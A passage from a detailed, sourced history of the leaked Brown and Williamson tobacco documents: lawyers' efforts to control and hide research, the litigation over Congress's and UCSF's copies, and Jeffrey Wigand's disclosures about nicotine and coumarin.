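BAT's scientists wrote candidly, which created a legal risk for Brown and Williamson. In 1970 David Hardy, of the law firm Shook, Hardy and Bacon, warned the company about BAT conference minutes that mentioned possible "adverse health reactions" to smoke, including lung cancer. He thought a company document that seemed to admit cigarettes cause disease "would likely be fatal to the defense". His firm would try to explain such statements, but he doubted an average juror would follow the "subtle distinctions".

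The company could not easily disown the research it was helping to pay for, so its lawyer J. Kendrick Wells looked for ways to keep the results from plaintiffs. The Los Angeles Times and PBS Frontline's *Act III, Scene 1* quote several of his memos.

| Date | What Wells proposed | How it could protect the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Send incoming research reports through the law department | The company could claim that its lawyers needed them for litigation |
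| June 1984 | Involve lawyers in all BAT's work on smoking and health, "from conception" | Lawyers could raise objections before there were any results |
| January 1985 | Remove "deadwood" from the research files and consider sending it to England | American plaintiffs would have more trouble getting it |
| February 1986 | Accept only half-page reports on each project, twice a year | The company would hold less information that a plaintiff could use |

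Wells acknowledged that even half a page might contain something harmful, or serve as a "road map" for a plaintiff's lawyer. In another paper from February 1986, he went through individual BAT projects and objected to one, on how smoke particles stay in the lungs, because "such data could be used by the plaintiff". The paper ended with a list of "excluded projects", which Frontline interprets as research the company meant to say it knew nothing about.

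Hanauer, Bero and colleagues (1995), in *Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits*, found that lawyers also tried to control the words scientists used. The overview article argued that if the companies had sincerely doubted that smoking was addictive or harmful, they would not have worried that new research would help their enemies. This doesn't quite follow. A company that honestly thought the evidence inconclusive might still fear what a jury would make of it, and that is more or less what Hardy wrote. Stronger evidence that the doubt was insincere comes from a 1984 memo in which Wells complained about BAT scientists and consultants "who believe cause is proven". He was worried because they disagreed with the company's public position, not because jurors might misunderstand them.

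Lawyers also influenced research outside the company. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) found that lawyers helped select the projects and that scientific merit played little part, although the industry told the public that it funded university scientists after proper review. The companies used the results for publicity and to influence policymakers, sometimes without revealing their involvement. In a 1979 letter to a tobacco lawyer, a professor at Louisiana State University enclosed a paper intended for the *New England Journal of Medicine* and wrote that he would await the lawyer's comments before submitting it.

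### The "deadwood" plan

The most suspicious of Wells's memos is dated 17 January 1985, when smokers' lawyers were demanding documents from all the big companies. Wells had gone through the research department's files and marked certain reports with an X, including the Janus studies. He advised Earl Kohnhorst, the vice president in charge, to have these papers boxed and stored in the basement, and said the company would consider shipping them to BAT. Kohnhorst was to tell his staff that they were removing deadwood, and nobody should make "any notes, memos or lists", according to the extract in PBS Frontline's *Act III, Scene 2*.

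The experts in law and legal ethics whom the Los Angeles Times consulted saw several problems with this explanation, although companies are allowed to throw away old files and many have a policy on how long to keep them. A lawyer was deciding which scientific reports had no further use. If the reports were useless, the company could have destroyed them instead of paying to store them abroad. Because there was no list, nobody outside the company could find out what had been removed. If the boxes had gone to England, Brown and Williamson could have argued that the documents were no longer its to produce.

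The plan may also have been illegal. In New Jersey, where the company faced claims, it was a crime to conceal or remove a document to keep it out of a court case one believed was pending or about to begin. A prosecutor would have had to prove that purpose and that somebody had carried out the plan. There is no evidence that anyone did, and the company would not say. Wells and Kohnhorst both declined to comment. BAT later denied in court that it had ever destroyed documents because they would have hurt it in smoking lawsuits.

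Brown and Williamson's resistance to discovery worked. The company faced fifty claims in the 1980s. The Los Angeles Times reached the lawyers in forty-nine and found that none had obtained significant documents before the case ended. In Washington state, Jimmy Newell, a shipyard worker with lung cancer, asked about the company's research on the health consequences of smoking. Brown and Williamson replied that the phrase "the health consequences of cigarette smoking" was too vague to understand. When Newell asked whether it had destroyed any documents on the subject, it called the question "overly broad and argumentative".

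### When privilege fails

Wells's plan to route reports through the law department relied on the work-product doctrine, which usually lets a company withhold material that it or its lawyers prepare for litigation. The doctrine does not cover a toxicology report that scientists would have written anyway, even if it goes through the law department.

Privilege also fails under the crime-fraud exception, which DeMoisey had been unable to use for Williams. Before a judge will read a document, the person seeking it must give reasonable grounds to suspect that the client used the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. The lawyer need not have known about the fraud. Privilege still protects a client who asks for help defending past misconduct, but not one who asks for help continuing it. On this test, Hardy's warning about how jurors would react looks like ordinary legal advice, but a plan to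 hide current research from customers who were still buying cigarettes is much harder to defend as privileged.

Courts eventually applied the exception to the industry. In 1998, partly on this ground, the judge in Minnesota's lawsuit ordered tobacco companies to hand over about 39,000 documents they had claimed as privileged. Scott Appleton, a Brown and Williamson scientist, told the jury in that case that he saw nothing inappropriate in lawyers advising scientists on how to write up research, according to Minnesota Daily's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers researchers consulted*. Appleton had a point, since companies in many industries ask lawyers to check reports for careless wording, but Wells had gone well beyond that when he objected to a study because of what it might find.

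### Film stars and teenagers

The files contain much less about marketing. The CDC, the federal public health agency, describes the San Francisco collection as mainly scientific studies, and none of the five JAMA articles was about advertising. One of the most popular items was a letter from Sylvester Stallone, the star of the *Rocky* films, who promised to use the company's cigarettes in five films for half a million dollars. Viewers would have had no reason to think they were watching an advertisement. The letter is not evidence that the company was aiming at teenagers, although they watched Stallone's films.

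Better evidence about young smokers came out later. According to a 1973 Brown and Williamson memo quoted in Multinational Monitor, Kool, the brand Williams smoked, was hardly growing among people over 25, and its growth was "from 16-25 year olds". The company was at least tracking smokers as young as 16.

### How the company answered

Thomas Sandefur, Brown and Williamson's chief executive, returned to Waxman's subcommittee on 23 June 1994, two days after Kessler had testified about the company's high-nicotine tobacco, Y-1. The Yeaman memo had been public for more than a month. Sandefur repeated that he did not believe nicotine was addictive, and said it was important to cigarettes for its taste.

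The claim about taste was easier to check against the company's papers than Sandefur's belief about addiction. *Nicotine and addiction* found little sign in the papers of research on how nicotine tastes. But the law firm had assembled the files for lawsuits about smokers' deaths, so research on flavour might have been kept elsewhere.

The company mostly refused to comment on the documents. Its spokesman Tom Fitzgerald told the Los Angeles Times that it could not discuss stolen papers covered by attorney-client privilege. It also complained that its opponents had selected the papers and were reading them out of context. Context does sometimes help the company, as with the diseases in Yeaman's memo, but in other cases the company offered little. Freedman, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, asked about a 1984 meeting at which a BAT research manager had discussed designing cigarettes that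 "aid smoker compensation". Compensation means getting more nicotine from a low-yield cigarette, for example by inhaling more deeply. Another spokesman, Joe Helewicz, replied that the issues were "probably much more complex" than the document indicated. That may be so, but only the company had the rest of the file, and it could not expect people to accept its reading of the papers while it refused to discuss them.

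The company's best argument was that much of the science had already been published. American researchers had reported in 1953 that tar from cigarettes caused tumours on the skin of mice, more than a decade before Janus began. Doctors could learn that smoking was dangerous without Brown and Williamson's files. Yeaman had considered this defence in 1963 and recognised that it might not impress jurors. If the evidence was so widely available, the company also had less excuse for telling customers that nobody had proved anything.

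### What 4,000 pages can prove

Williams took the papers that struck him as most damaging, so nobody can use them to estimate how many of the company's scientists thought smoking caused cancer, or how often its lawyers interfered with research. They can still prove that Yeaman wrote a particular sentence or that Wells made a particular plan, because the company confirmed the papers were genuine by demanding them back.

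The files also belonged to only one company and its parent. Yeaman's opinion, for example, is not evidence of what anybody at Philip Morris or R.J. Reynolds knew. Glantz said in PBS Frontline's *Stanton Glantz* that the files gave the first clear and comprehensive view inside the tobacco industry, but "comprehensive" is too strong.

In 1998, courts forced seven manufacturers and two affiliated organisations to release over 35 million pages of documents, according to Hirschhorn's *The Tobacco Industry Documents*. Williams's documents would have made up about one page in 9,000. The new papers supported much of what Glantz's team had concluded about nicotine. Multinational Monitor's *Smoking Guns II* describes a 1963 memo to BAT from a Brown and Williamson researcher who thought that sales probably rose and fell with nicotine levels. He wrote that the company was already working on breeding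 tobacco with "any level of nicotine desired".

The larger collection also showed that lawyers and managers at other companies were careful about what their scientists put on file. A memo discussed at the Minnesota trial showed that R.J. Reynolds "invalidated" about fifteen research reports a year. Some of the reasons were legitimate, such as errors in interpreting data, but the memo's author also suggested having scientists rewrite sections that seemed "objectionable". Guardino (2007) used the released documents and court records to examine lawyers' part in research and concealment across the industry.

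The government relied on many such documents in its civil suit against the companies. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found Brown and Williamson liable along with its main competitors. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that she held that the defendants had suppressed research, destroyed documents and manipulated nicotine to sustain addiction. Her finding about destruction concerned the defendants as a group, so it does not establish what happened to the boxes of deadwood.

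Even the 35 million pages are incomplete. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Privileged and Confidential Documents* explains that six of its company collections, including Brown and Williamson's and BAT's, contain entries for documents the companies withheld. Williams had chosen documents because they would hurt the company, whereas in the later releases the companies' lawyers decided which papers to claim as privileged, and judges reviewed only some of those claims.

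## The company's attempts to get the files back

By mid-May 1994, Congress, several newspapers and a professor in San Francisco had copies of Brown and Williamson's documents. The company already had a Kentucky court order against Merrell Williams, but the order did not bind any of them. Over the next year, the company went to court in Washington, Virginia and California to trace and recover the documents.

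### The subpoenas to Waxman and Wyden

On 5 May 1994 Henry Waxman wrote to Brown and Williamson that his subcommittee had "recently learned" of its 1960s research on how nicotine affects the body, and asked for copies. The first newspaper story appeared two days later. The next day, Waxman said in a radio interview that the subcommittee had received documents "evidently stolen" from a law firm.

The company went back to Thomas Wine, the judge in its Kentucky case, and a Washington court, acting on his authority, issued subpoenas to Waxman and Ron Wyden. The subpoenas ordered the two congressmen to come to the offices of the company's lawyers at 9 a.m. on 19 May and bring every Brown and Williamson document they had. Only the company's lawyers could ask questions.

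The congressmen moved the dispute to federal court instead. Federal officials can usually do this when someone takes them to a state court over their official work, but the company objected that a subpoena is not a lawsuit. The federal judges allowed the move because they saw no point in making the congressmen wait until a local judge was about to punish them for disobeying the subpoena.

Waxman and Wyden relied on the Speech or Debate Clause, under which members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for "any Speech or Debate in either House". The clause comes from the English Bill of Rights of 1689 and is meant to keep the legislature independent of hostile officials and courts. The Supreme Court had long applied it to everything members do as part of legislating, including investigations. It does not protect a member who takes a bribe or repeats a libel outside Congress.

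Judge Harold Greene cancelled the subpoenas on 6 June, calling the Speech or Debate Clause an "insuperable obstacle" to the company. Congress was investigating Brown and Williamson, and Greene considered the company's attempt to question the investigators plain and apparently intentional interference. The company said it wanted only copies and supplying them would do no harm. But copies might have helped it identify the source, whom the subcommittee had promised to keep confidential, and other sources might then have been afraid to come forward. The Congressional Research Service's *The Speech or Debate Clause* later cited Greene's ruling as authority on demands for congressional documents.

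Greene's second reason was the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law override state law. He argued that if a Kentucky court could summon members of Congress and their papers for a private lawsuit, so could every other state court. He also accused the company of using the subpoenas to intimidate Williams and the congressmen, and speculated about what the documents would show, although he had not seen them.

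### What the appeal court left open

Writing for a three-judge appeal court in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp., Appellant, v. Merrell Williams, et al., Appellees*, Silberman (1995) upheld Greene's decision but took the company's arguments more seriously than Greene had.

The company argued that the clause mainly protects members of Congress from being sued, and gives them weaker protection against having to produce evidence in somebody else's case. Silberman thought this was backwards, since the clause mentions questioning but not lawsuits. The small effort of copying a few boxes of paper made no difference, because judges would otherwise have to measure the inconvenience of every subpoena.

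The company's best precedent was a 1972 case about the Pentagon Papers, a classified government study of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court had allowed a grand jury to ask how Senator Mike Gravel had obtained the papers. Silberman replied that the grand jury was investigating a crime, and that if private litigants had the same right, anyone facing questions from Congress could sue and demand to see the committee's files.

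Brown and Williamson's other argument, which was harder to answer, was that using leaked papers was not a proper part of legislating. If the subcommittee had subpoenaed the papers from the company instead, the company could have claimed attorney-client privilege. Silberman assumed that Williams had stolen the papers and that they were privileged, and he agreed that the argument had "some appeal". He doubted that Congress could keep whatever it received, and imagined a thief giving a committee the psychiatric records of an unpopular witness. He also suggested that members who knowingly received stolen property might face prosecution.

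The company had asked for the wrong remedy, because it still had the originals and another set of copies would not restore its property or its secrets. It said it needed the copies to prove damages against Williams, to preserve its claims of privilege and to find out exactly what he had taken. Silberman answered that so many other people had the papers that Congress's set could hardly affect the damages. To preserve its privilege, the company needed only to show that it had tried to get the papers back.

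Brown and Williamson kept going to court over papers that anyone could read about in a newspaper, perhaps partly to protect its legal privilege. If a company ignores a leak, a court may later rule that it has given up that privilege, so even a lawsuit it expects to lose can be worth bringing.

Silberman rejected Greene's argument from the Supremacy Clause, which the congressmen no longer defended. He also distanced the appeal court from Greene's remarks about the documents and the company's motives, and said that nobody could seriously want to encourage Americans to steal documents for Congress. His ruling was therefore narrow. It barred Brown and Williamson from searching a committee's files for its own purposes, but it did not decide whether an owner could ever recover stolen papers from Congress, and it did not protect Williams.

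The company also subpoenaed reporters and news organisations. In late July 1994 a Virginia judge, Paul Sheridan, cancelled its subpoena to *USA Today*, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Judge quashes tobacco company subpoena* (1994). Sheridan applied much the same test that Philip Morris later faced when it tried to identify Deep Cough. He found that Brown and Williamson had neither shown that it needed the information nor tried other ways of getting it.

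### A parcel from Mr. Butts

On 12 May 1994 a box of about 4,000 pages arrived at Stanton Glantz's office at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The only name in the return address was "Mr. Butts", a talking cigarette in the comic strip *Doonesbury*. Maurice writes in *Stan Glantz, tobacco warrior* that the sender was a lawyer who had received the papers from Williams, but does not name the lawyer. Glantz had worked mainly on heart disease and second-hand smoke, and first thought of passing the box to a lawyer who sued tobacco companies. Then he started reading and "got sucked in, like with a cheap novel".

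Glantz let reporters, officials and lawyers see the papers if they agreed not to name him. Newspapers called him "a professor". Brown and Williamson guessed that they meant Richard Daynard, the law professor who had once warned Williams that he would go to jail, and subpoenaed Daynard's files. Glantz recalled in Times Higher Education that, to give his team time to work, Daynard fought the subpoena for several months until a court dismissed it.

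Glantz's office was very small, and the visitors were becoming a nuisance, so he gave the box to the university library. The library kept the papers with its rare and valuable material, which only one person could use at a time, and a waiting list soon formed. Karen Butter, the deputy director, suggested scanning the papers onto a CD-ROM, and the library later decided to put them on the web as well. Glantz told Weiner that none of this was legal strategy and that his "only concern" was that his office was too crowded.

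In January 1995, a lawyer for a Mississippi barber, a non-smoker who had developed lung cancer, asked a judge to accept the papers as evidence. He argued that they could not be secret because they were in a public university's library. The judge was not persuaded, but Brown and Williamson learned from the argument where the papers were.

In early February one of the company's lawyers, the former federal judge Barbara Caulfield, visited the library with a team of investigators. She demanded that the library return the papers, close them to readers in the meantime, and supply a list of everyone who had seen them. California law protects the privacy of library records, and the university refused all three demands. Glantz observed that Caulfield had settled any doubt about whether the papers were genuine. The company sued, and its investigators watched readers through the reading room's glass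 walls and stayed after the library asked them to leave.

### From property to publication

Brown and Williamson first claimed that the university had the company's stolen property and should give it back. In mid-February it obtained a temporary order stopping the university from showing or publishing the papers, which then went to the campus police office for safekeeping.

Christopher Patti, the university's lawyer, pointed out that nothing was missing from the company's files. The library had only copies, so the company's real aim was to stop people from learning what was in them. The library had opened the copies to the public and was preparing to publish them, so taking them away would also have stopped a publication. If they had stayed in Glantz's office, a judge might have treated the case as only a dispute over physical property.

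American courts are very reluctant to forbid publication in advance. A judge can rarely justify such an order, called a prior restraint, under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, even though the government said this would endanger national security. Brown and Williamson could not claim anything so serious. Patti said the resemblance to the Pentagon Papers case became much clearer once the university was talking about "real publication".

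At a hearing in May the company asked the trial court for an injunction against publication, a neutral receiver to keep the papers, or an order to hand them over. The court refused all three requests on 25 May. It accepted that the papers were leaked copies rather than stolen property and was unwilling to keep the information from the public.

According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *School wins right to display controversial tobacco documents* (1995), the trial court left its temporary order in force for another 20 days so the company could appeal. The Court of Appeal refused on 23 June to extend it (the date is from the CDC's web page *Background on the Documents that Appear on this Web Site*). The university agreed to wait a few more days while the company went to the California Supreme Court, which turned it down without comment on 29 June.

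The California Supreme Court only declined to keep the temporary ban in place while Brown and Williamson pursued its appeal. It did not rule that the university had a right to publish. Weiner therefore overstates the result by calling it a "decisive First Amendment victory", as does the UCSF Industry Documents Library by reporting that the court rejected the company's appeal. In practice, the distinction soon stopped mattering to the company, because no later ruling could make the papers secret again once they were online.

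### Eight thousand pages online

The university began publishing the papers on the web at midnight on 30 June 1995 and recorded the first visitors within minutes. It started with documents from Waxman's office, which it had already scanned, and added more each day for six weeks, until it had posted 8,000 pages. The collection was by then much larger than the original parcel, partly because it included documents that Brown and Williamson had released to answer the newspaper stories.

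In the first five weeks, users requested more than 52,000 documents. Counts for roughly the first year range from 420,000 to more than 500,000 pages, sent to about 44,000 internet addresses. These figures do not measure how many people read the papers, since a university might share one address and one lawyer might open hundreds of pages. By comparison, the reading room had admitted one person at a time. The library also sold the collection on CD-ROM for $250, mainly to other libraries, and covered its costs even though the same pages were free on the web.

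### Could a library launder stolen papers?

A Brown and Williamson spokesman said the ruling invited anyone to steal documents and "launder them through the U.C.S.F. library", so that lawyers suing the company could call them public. The Mississippi barber's lawyer had tried exactly that, and even Weiner, who admired the university, found the spokesman's point hard to dispute.

A judge does not have to admit a document as evidence just because it is in a library, and under Silberman's reasoning a company can keep its privilege over a stolen document if it tries to recover it. But leaked documents are still more useful to a plaintiff when anyone can consult them. Glantz wrote that the documents played a key part in August 1996, when a Florida jury awarded $750,000 to a smoker with lung cancer.

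The university's argument that it had only copies is a weak answer to the charge of laundering. A thief who photocopies a patient's medical file also leaves the original in place, and few people would want a library to publish the copy. The university had better grounds for its case: it had played no part in taking the papers, they concerned a danger to millions of people, newspapers had already reported much of their contents, and an order against one library would not have recovered the other copies.

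Those grounds would not cover every leaked file, and archivists debated the risks of accepting such files on an email list for nearly a month. Some worried about papers of uncertain origin, and wondered whether businesses would stop trusting archives with their records or start keeping fewer of them. A company that shreds its files to avoid a leak also deprives courts and historians of them, though Brown and Williamson's lawyers had been planning to clear out the research files years before any library was involved.

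### The publishers who said no

By early 1995 Glantz and his colleagues had finished a book about the papers, *The Cigarette Papers*. Their agent, Jane Dystel, expected to sell it within two weeks. Several editors called it "the Pentagon Papers of tobacco" before their legal departments read the proposal. More than two dozen publishers turned it down, or more than thirty by Glantz's count.

The lawyers feared the cost of defending a libel suit from Brown and Williamson, even one that a judge eventually threw out, though they generally did not think the company would win. Diane Wachtell of the New Press, a small publisher of controversial books, consulted ten lawyers, who all predicted that the company would sue whether or not it had grounds. "Financially we'd be out of business", she said, before the firm could prove its right to publish. Brown and Williamson had not contacted the publishers,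 but their fear was reasonable at a time when Philip Morris was suing ABC for $10 billion.

Some of the editors denied that they had been afraid. Dutton's editor said the book would not work commercially, and Viking's said it "wasn't a strong editorial package". The editor at Basic Books said it would not have been viable for a general readership, although Dystel remembered him blaming the lawyers. They may have been telling the truth, since the book was a long technical study by medical researchers, and Glantz admits that some editors found it dull. But *60 Minutes* and *Newsweek* were interested in Glantz, and publishers usually like that kind of publicity. Kirk Jensen of Oxford University Press said that he "wasn't courageous enough", but also that his marketing staff thought the book too scholarly, which left little reason to take on the tobacco industry.

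The University of California Press accepted the book after the university had won in court. Its executive editor, Naomi Schneider, thought that the California Supreme Court's decision gave the press some protection. This was optimistic, because the court had not ruled on the merits and a libel claim would have raised different questions. Her stronger reason was that the university's lawyers had already fought Brown and Williamson and seemed willing to do so again, which was backing that a small publisher did not have. The book came out in spring 1996 and sold well for an academic book. Nobody had sued by that September.

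### The American Medical Association

JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, had taken the risk earlier by publishing the team's five articles in July 1995. Its lawyers warned the editor, George Lundberg, that Brown and Williamson might retaliate. Drummond Rennie, the deputy editor, said the public had an enormous right to know about something that was killing people "on a huge scale", and that this made a doctor very persuasive when arguing with lawyers. The editors took the decision to the association's trustees, who backed it unanimously.

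The trustees also signed an editorial, apparently the first in the journal's history of more than a century that the whole board had helped to write. They accused the companies of deceiving the public about a product that their own research had shown to be dangerous. They urged politicians, medical schools and researchers to refuse tobacco money, and called on the government to stop funding cancer research organisations that accepted it. They also supported lawsuits to make the companies repay what public health programmes had spent on smoking-related disease. Thomas Huston, an official of the association, told Usborne he hoped the documents would persuade people to stop treating tobacco as an ordinary industry.

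The association was in an awkward position to give this advice. *AMA Rewrites Tobacco History* reports that it accepted $18 million from tobacco companies, including Brown and Williamson, for research between 1964 and 1978. It wanted the goodwill of congressmen from tobacco states, who were helping it to oppose Medicare, the government health insurance programme for older people. A 1971 memo described the association as regarding its relations with the industry as "a great liability" but anxious not to offend those congressmen. As late as 1982, a memo told JAMA's staff that tobacco was too controversial to cover. This history makes the editorial look less brave, but the trustees also knew from experience how research money could buy a medical organisation's silence.

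A week after the articles appeared, the House Appropriations Committee moved to end the National Cancer Institute grant that had partly paid for them. Weiner reports that Congress had never singled out one of the institute's grants in this way, and that the committee's staff director was a former Philip Morris lobbyist. The articles were probably not the only reason, because the *Washington Times* had been attacking the grant since the spring. The committee officially objected that Glantz was studying politics rather than cancer. Donna Shalala, the health secretary, replied that state and local policies were an essential part of tobacco control. After a long campaign by universities and cancer charities, Congress backed down and Glantz kept his funding.

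## What Jeffrey Wigand disclosed and what it cost

Jeffrey Wigand ran research and development at Brown and Williamson from January 1989 to March 1993. The best-known papers that Merrell Williams copied predated his time there, so Wigand could describe a period they did not cover, including conversations that nobody had written down. But the company could fire him, sue him and investigate his private life.

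### From medical equipment to cigarettes

Wigand had a doctorate in biochemistry and had spent nearly twenty years in health-care companies. He had lost one senior job, fallen out with the owner of the next company, and been a consultant for a year when a recruiter suggested Brown and Williamson. In the *Vanity Fair* profile *The Man Who Knew Too Much*, Brenner (1996) reports that BAT's head of research, Alan Heard, wanted a cigarette to compete with Premier, a low-tar product from R.J. Reynolds. Wigand thought he could make smoking less dangerous. The job also paid $300,000 a year, more than he had ever earned, and came with a staff of 243 and a budget of more than $30 million.

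Three months after Brown and Williamson hired Wigand, R.J. Reynolds withdrew Premier because it tasted unpleasant. Brown and Williamson then had much less reason to employ an outsider, but Wigand stayed. He thought his laboratory looked like a school chemistry room from the 1950s. It had no physicist or toxicologist, so he hired one of each.

### The Vancouver minutes

In September 1989 Wigand went to Vancouver for the annual meeting of senior scientists from BAT's companies, where one subject was how to test the harmfulness of smoke. He later accused the company's lawyers of gutting the minutes. *Day 92* (2012), an account of his testimony in a Montreal class action against tobacco companies, describes three versions of the minutes that BAT's Canadian subsidiary, Imperial Tobacco, had handed over.

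| Version | Length | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Written on the last day of the meeting | 15 pages | |
| Sent to participants a week later | 12 pages | The word "addiction" and a decision to phase out research on how smoking causes disease |
| Sent out about ten weeks later | 3 pages | Also several other parts of the meeting, including a decision to meet again about biological testing |

Wigand said he passed the 12-page version to Thomas Sandefur, then the company's president, and was reprimanded soon afterwards. "Bringing up biotesting and addiction was wrong," he recalled. In his account, the company then assigned J. Kendrick Wells, the lawyer behind the "deadwood" plan, to finish the minutes, and Wells produced the three-page version. Wells testified that Raymond Pritchard, then chief executive, had told Wigand to revise the minutes.

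The surviving versions prove that somebody cut the minutes, but not who did it. They also show that Wigand's memory was inexact. In 1995 he accused Wells of deleting 12 pages, and he told CBS that the original had been about 18 pages long. By 2012 he accepted that he had not seen the 15-page version until he was preparing for the Montreal trial, so Wells could have removed only about nine pages from the version Wigand knew. The rebuke over addiction is harder to explain, because the word was already missing from the version Wigand sent to Sandefur. Sandefur may have heard about the discussion some other way.

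After Vancouver, Wigand said, BAT called its scientists to New York and told them that a lawyer would be involved in every document they produced. He later testified in the US government's civil suit that lawyers "vetted" scientific papers to remove anything an opponent could use in court, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2005). Wells had proposed something very similar in 1984, before Vancouver. His memo does not show that anybody acted on the proposal, but Wigand could describe how the system worked. Wigand said Wells accompanied him to scientific meetings, and he called Wells "my bodyguard".

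### The safer cigarette and the pipe tobacco

Wigand said he took his complaints to Sandefur, who told him he did not want to hear any more about a safer cigarette. According to the transcript of 60 Minutes' *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (1996), Sandefur's reason was that it "would put us under extreme exposure with every other product". Calling one cigarette safer would more or less admit that the rest were unsafe. Lawyers for Sandefur and the company said Wigand's accounts of these conversations were absolutely false.

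No document records this conversation, but it is plausible because newspapers had found similar reasoning in the company's files in 1994. Wigand later made some admissions that helped the company. In a deposition reported by the West Virginia Record, he agreed that he had spent more than $30 million on the laboratory and had approved research on safer cigarettes that Brown and Williamson sponsored at three universities. The company had therefore not banned the subject altogether, although paying for university research falls well short of selling a safer product.

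His complaint about coumarin, a sweet flavouring that causes liver tumours in mice, had more support. Brown and Williamson had removed it from its cigarettes, but documents that 60 Minutes obtained showed the company was still using it in Sir Walter Raleigh pipe tobacco in 1992. Late that year Wigand read a report from the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, with new evidence that coumarin causes cancer in rats and mice. He said he wrote to Sandefur that he could not in conscience go on using it, and was told that the company would keep looking for a substitute because removing coumarin would hurt sales. He also said that the company's toxicologist, Scott Appleton, refused to write a memo backing him up. Appleton declined to comment.

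The company did not deny using coumarin, but its lawyer Gordon Smith told reporters that it had stopped and that it had used the flavouring "in a manner that was entirely safe for humans". Wigand exaggerated the danger by calling coumarin a "lung-specific carcinogen". The researchers had put it into the animals' stomachs rather than their lungs, and 60 Minutes said they had linked it to various cancers. Some newspapers called coumarin an ingredient of rat poison, but Brenner says only that it resembles one. Still, the company had already thought it wise to remove coumarin from its cigarettes, which makes Smith's claim of complete safety hard to accept.

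### The dismissal and the severance suit

Sandefur became chief executive in January 1993, and on 24 March the company fired Wigand and had him escorted from the building. Wigand blamed the argument over coumarin. He said the company told him he communicated badly and performed poorly, and Smith later added that he had been untruthful and abusive to colleagues. His appraisals in the company's own records were good for three years and bad only in the fourth.

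That pattern fits Wigand's account of a growing conflict over health, but it would also fit a clash of personalities. Wigand may well have been right about coumarin and also hard to work with. Earl Kohnhorst, the executive to whom Wells had addressed the deadwood memo, had apparently warned him in the summer of 1992 that he was difficult to work with and talked too much. Wigand was open about his contempt for Sandefur, and told Brenner that he had never met anyone so stupid when it came to reading or communicating.

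Wigand left with severance pay and medical cover for his family. The cover mattered because one of his daughters had spina bifida, a defect of the spine, and needed expensive daily care. He complained about the severance terms to a friend at the company, who told Wigand's former boss. A few months after firing him, Brown and Williamson sued him for breach of contract, claiming that even discussing his severance violated his confidentiality agreement. It also cut off his severance pay and the medical cover.

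The company restored Wigand's benefits only after he signed a stricter, lifelong agreement. Brenner describes it as so broad that Wigand could break it by discussing anything about the company. He later testified that his concern was "primarily the health care benefits for my daughter". The company had obtained his silence without having to persuade a judge that anything he knew was a trade secret. This may have been a mistake for the company, because Wigand said he would probably have found another job and gone away if it had left him alone.

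### An informant for the FDA

Government investigators contacted Wigand in the spring of 1994. According to 60 Minutes, he notified Brown and Williamson before he talked to the investigators, but the FDA kept his identity secret from the public. He visited David Kessler several times. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. David A. Kessler* (2004), Kessler remembers him as "exceptionally anxious". Other informants were also frightened, and Kessler knew some of them only by code names.

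Kessler's rule was to trust no informant until the agency had checked what he said. Wigand suggested looking for patents on tobacco bred and genetically engineered to contain more nicotine. An FDA librarian searched the databases and found one in Brazil, written in Portuguese. The agency had it translated twice, once by the State Department and once by an employee who spoke the language.

Brown and Williamson's patent described a tobacco plant called Y-1, whose leaves were about 6 per cent nicotine by weight, roughly twice as much as ordinary tobacco of the same type. In May the FDA had asked the company whether it had bred tobacco to control nicotine. Its representatives said no, and added that industry agreements made it impractical to grow or sell high-nicotine tobacco in the United States. Wells conceded only that the company might have given some money to university studies. In June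 the company's representatives admitted that it had grown Y-1 in Brazil and shipped it to the United States, after the FDA produced evidence of this.

Kessler described Y-1 to Waxman's subcommittee on 21 June 1994. The company had between 3.5 and 4 million pounds of it in stock, with more in Brazil, and had used it in about five varieties of cigarette sold in the United States, probably under the Viceroy, Richland and Raleigh brands. It had applied for an American patent but abandoned the application about a week before Kessler first testified in March. A few days after the chief executives testified in April, company officials wrote to colleagues in Brazil that they no longer had a "requirement" for Y-1.

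Sandefur responded to Kessler two days later, accusing him of grandstanding and saying that brands with Y-1 delivered essentially the same nicotine as the products they replaced. The company had told the FDA that it wanted to lower tar while keeping nicotine the same. This is a fair answer to the charge that it was making cigarettes stronger, but it confirms Kessler's main point, that the company chose how much nicotine smokers got. It also contradicts the industry's claim that nicotine follows tar. The company had known that claim was wrong since at least July 1985, when an internal memo reported that cigarettes made with high-nicotine tobacco had 25 to 30 per cent less tar for each unit of nicotine than comparable Merit cigarettes, a Philip Morris brand.

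The company still maintained that nicotine was there for taste. This is hard to believe, because its American patent application described Y-1 as having a pleasant taste and aroma, "contrary to other high nicotine content tobaccos". If nicotine-rich tobacco usually tastes bad, a company interested only in flavour would have little reason to breed it.

The criminal case over Y-1 concerned seed exports, not addiction. DNA Plant Technology, a California biotechnology firm, had worked on the plant, and the plant's seeds were sent to Brazil when exporting tobacco seed without a permit was illegal. In 1998 the firm pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour count of conspiring to break that law, which Congress had repealed in 1991.

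Wigand also explained to the FDA how ammonia affects nicotine. Ammonia, a base, converts some of the nicotine in tobacco into a "free" form that the body may absorb faster. The FDA then obtained a 1991 Brown and Williamson handbook for leaf blenders on "root technology". Kessler understood from Wigand that this was a code name for ammonia technology. The handbook associated free nicotine with greater "impact" and satisfaction.

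On television, Wigand was careful to say that the company was "not spiking nicotine" but did manipulate it, avoiding the mistake that had cost ABC so much. The tobacco companies continued to deny manipulating nicotine levels. The handbook is good evidence that the company cared about nicotine's effect on smokers, but it does not directly contradict those denials, since ammonia changes the form of the nicotine rather than the amount.

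Kessler could present the Y-1 evidence without naming Wigand or relying on his word. This was the safest way for Wigand to help, and it left the company little to attack.

### The deposition in Pascagoula

Wigand lost this protection in 1995. CBS had interviewed him in August but held the interview back, and his name leaked to a newspaper. In November Brown and Williamson sued him again for breaking his confidentiality agreement, and a Kentucky judge ordered him not to disclose the company's secrets. Meanwhile, Mississippi had subpoenaed him to give a deposition in its lawsuit over the cost of treating sick smokers.

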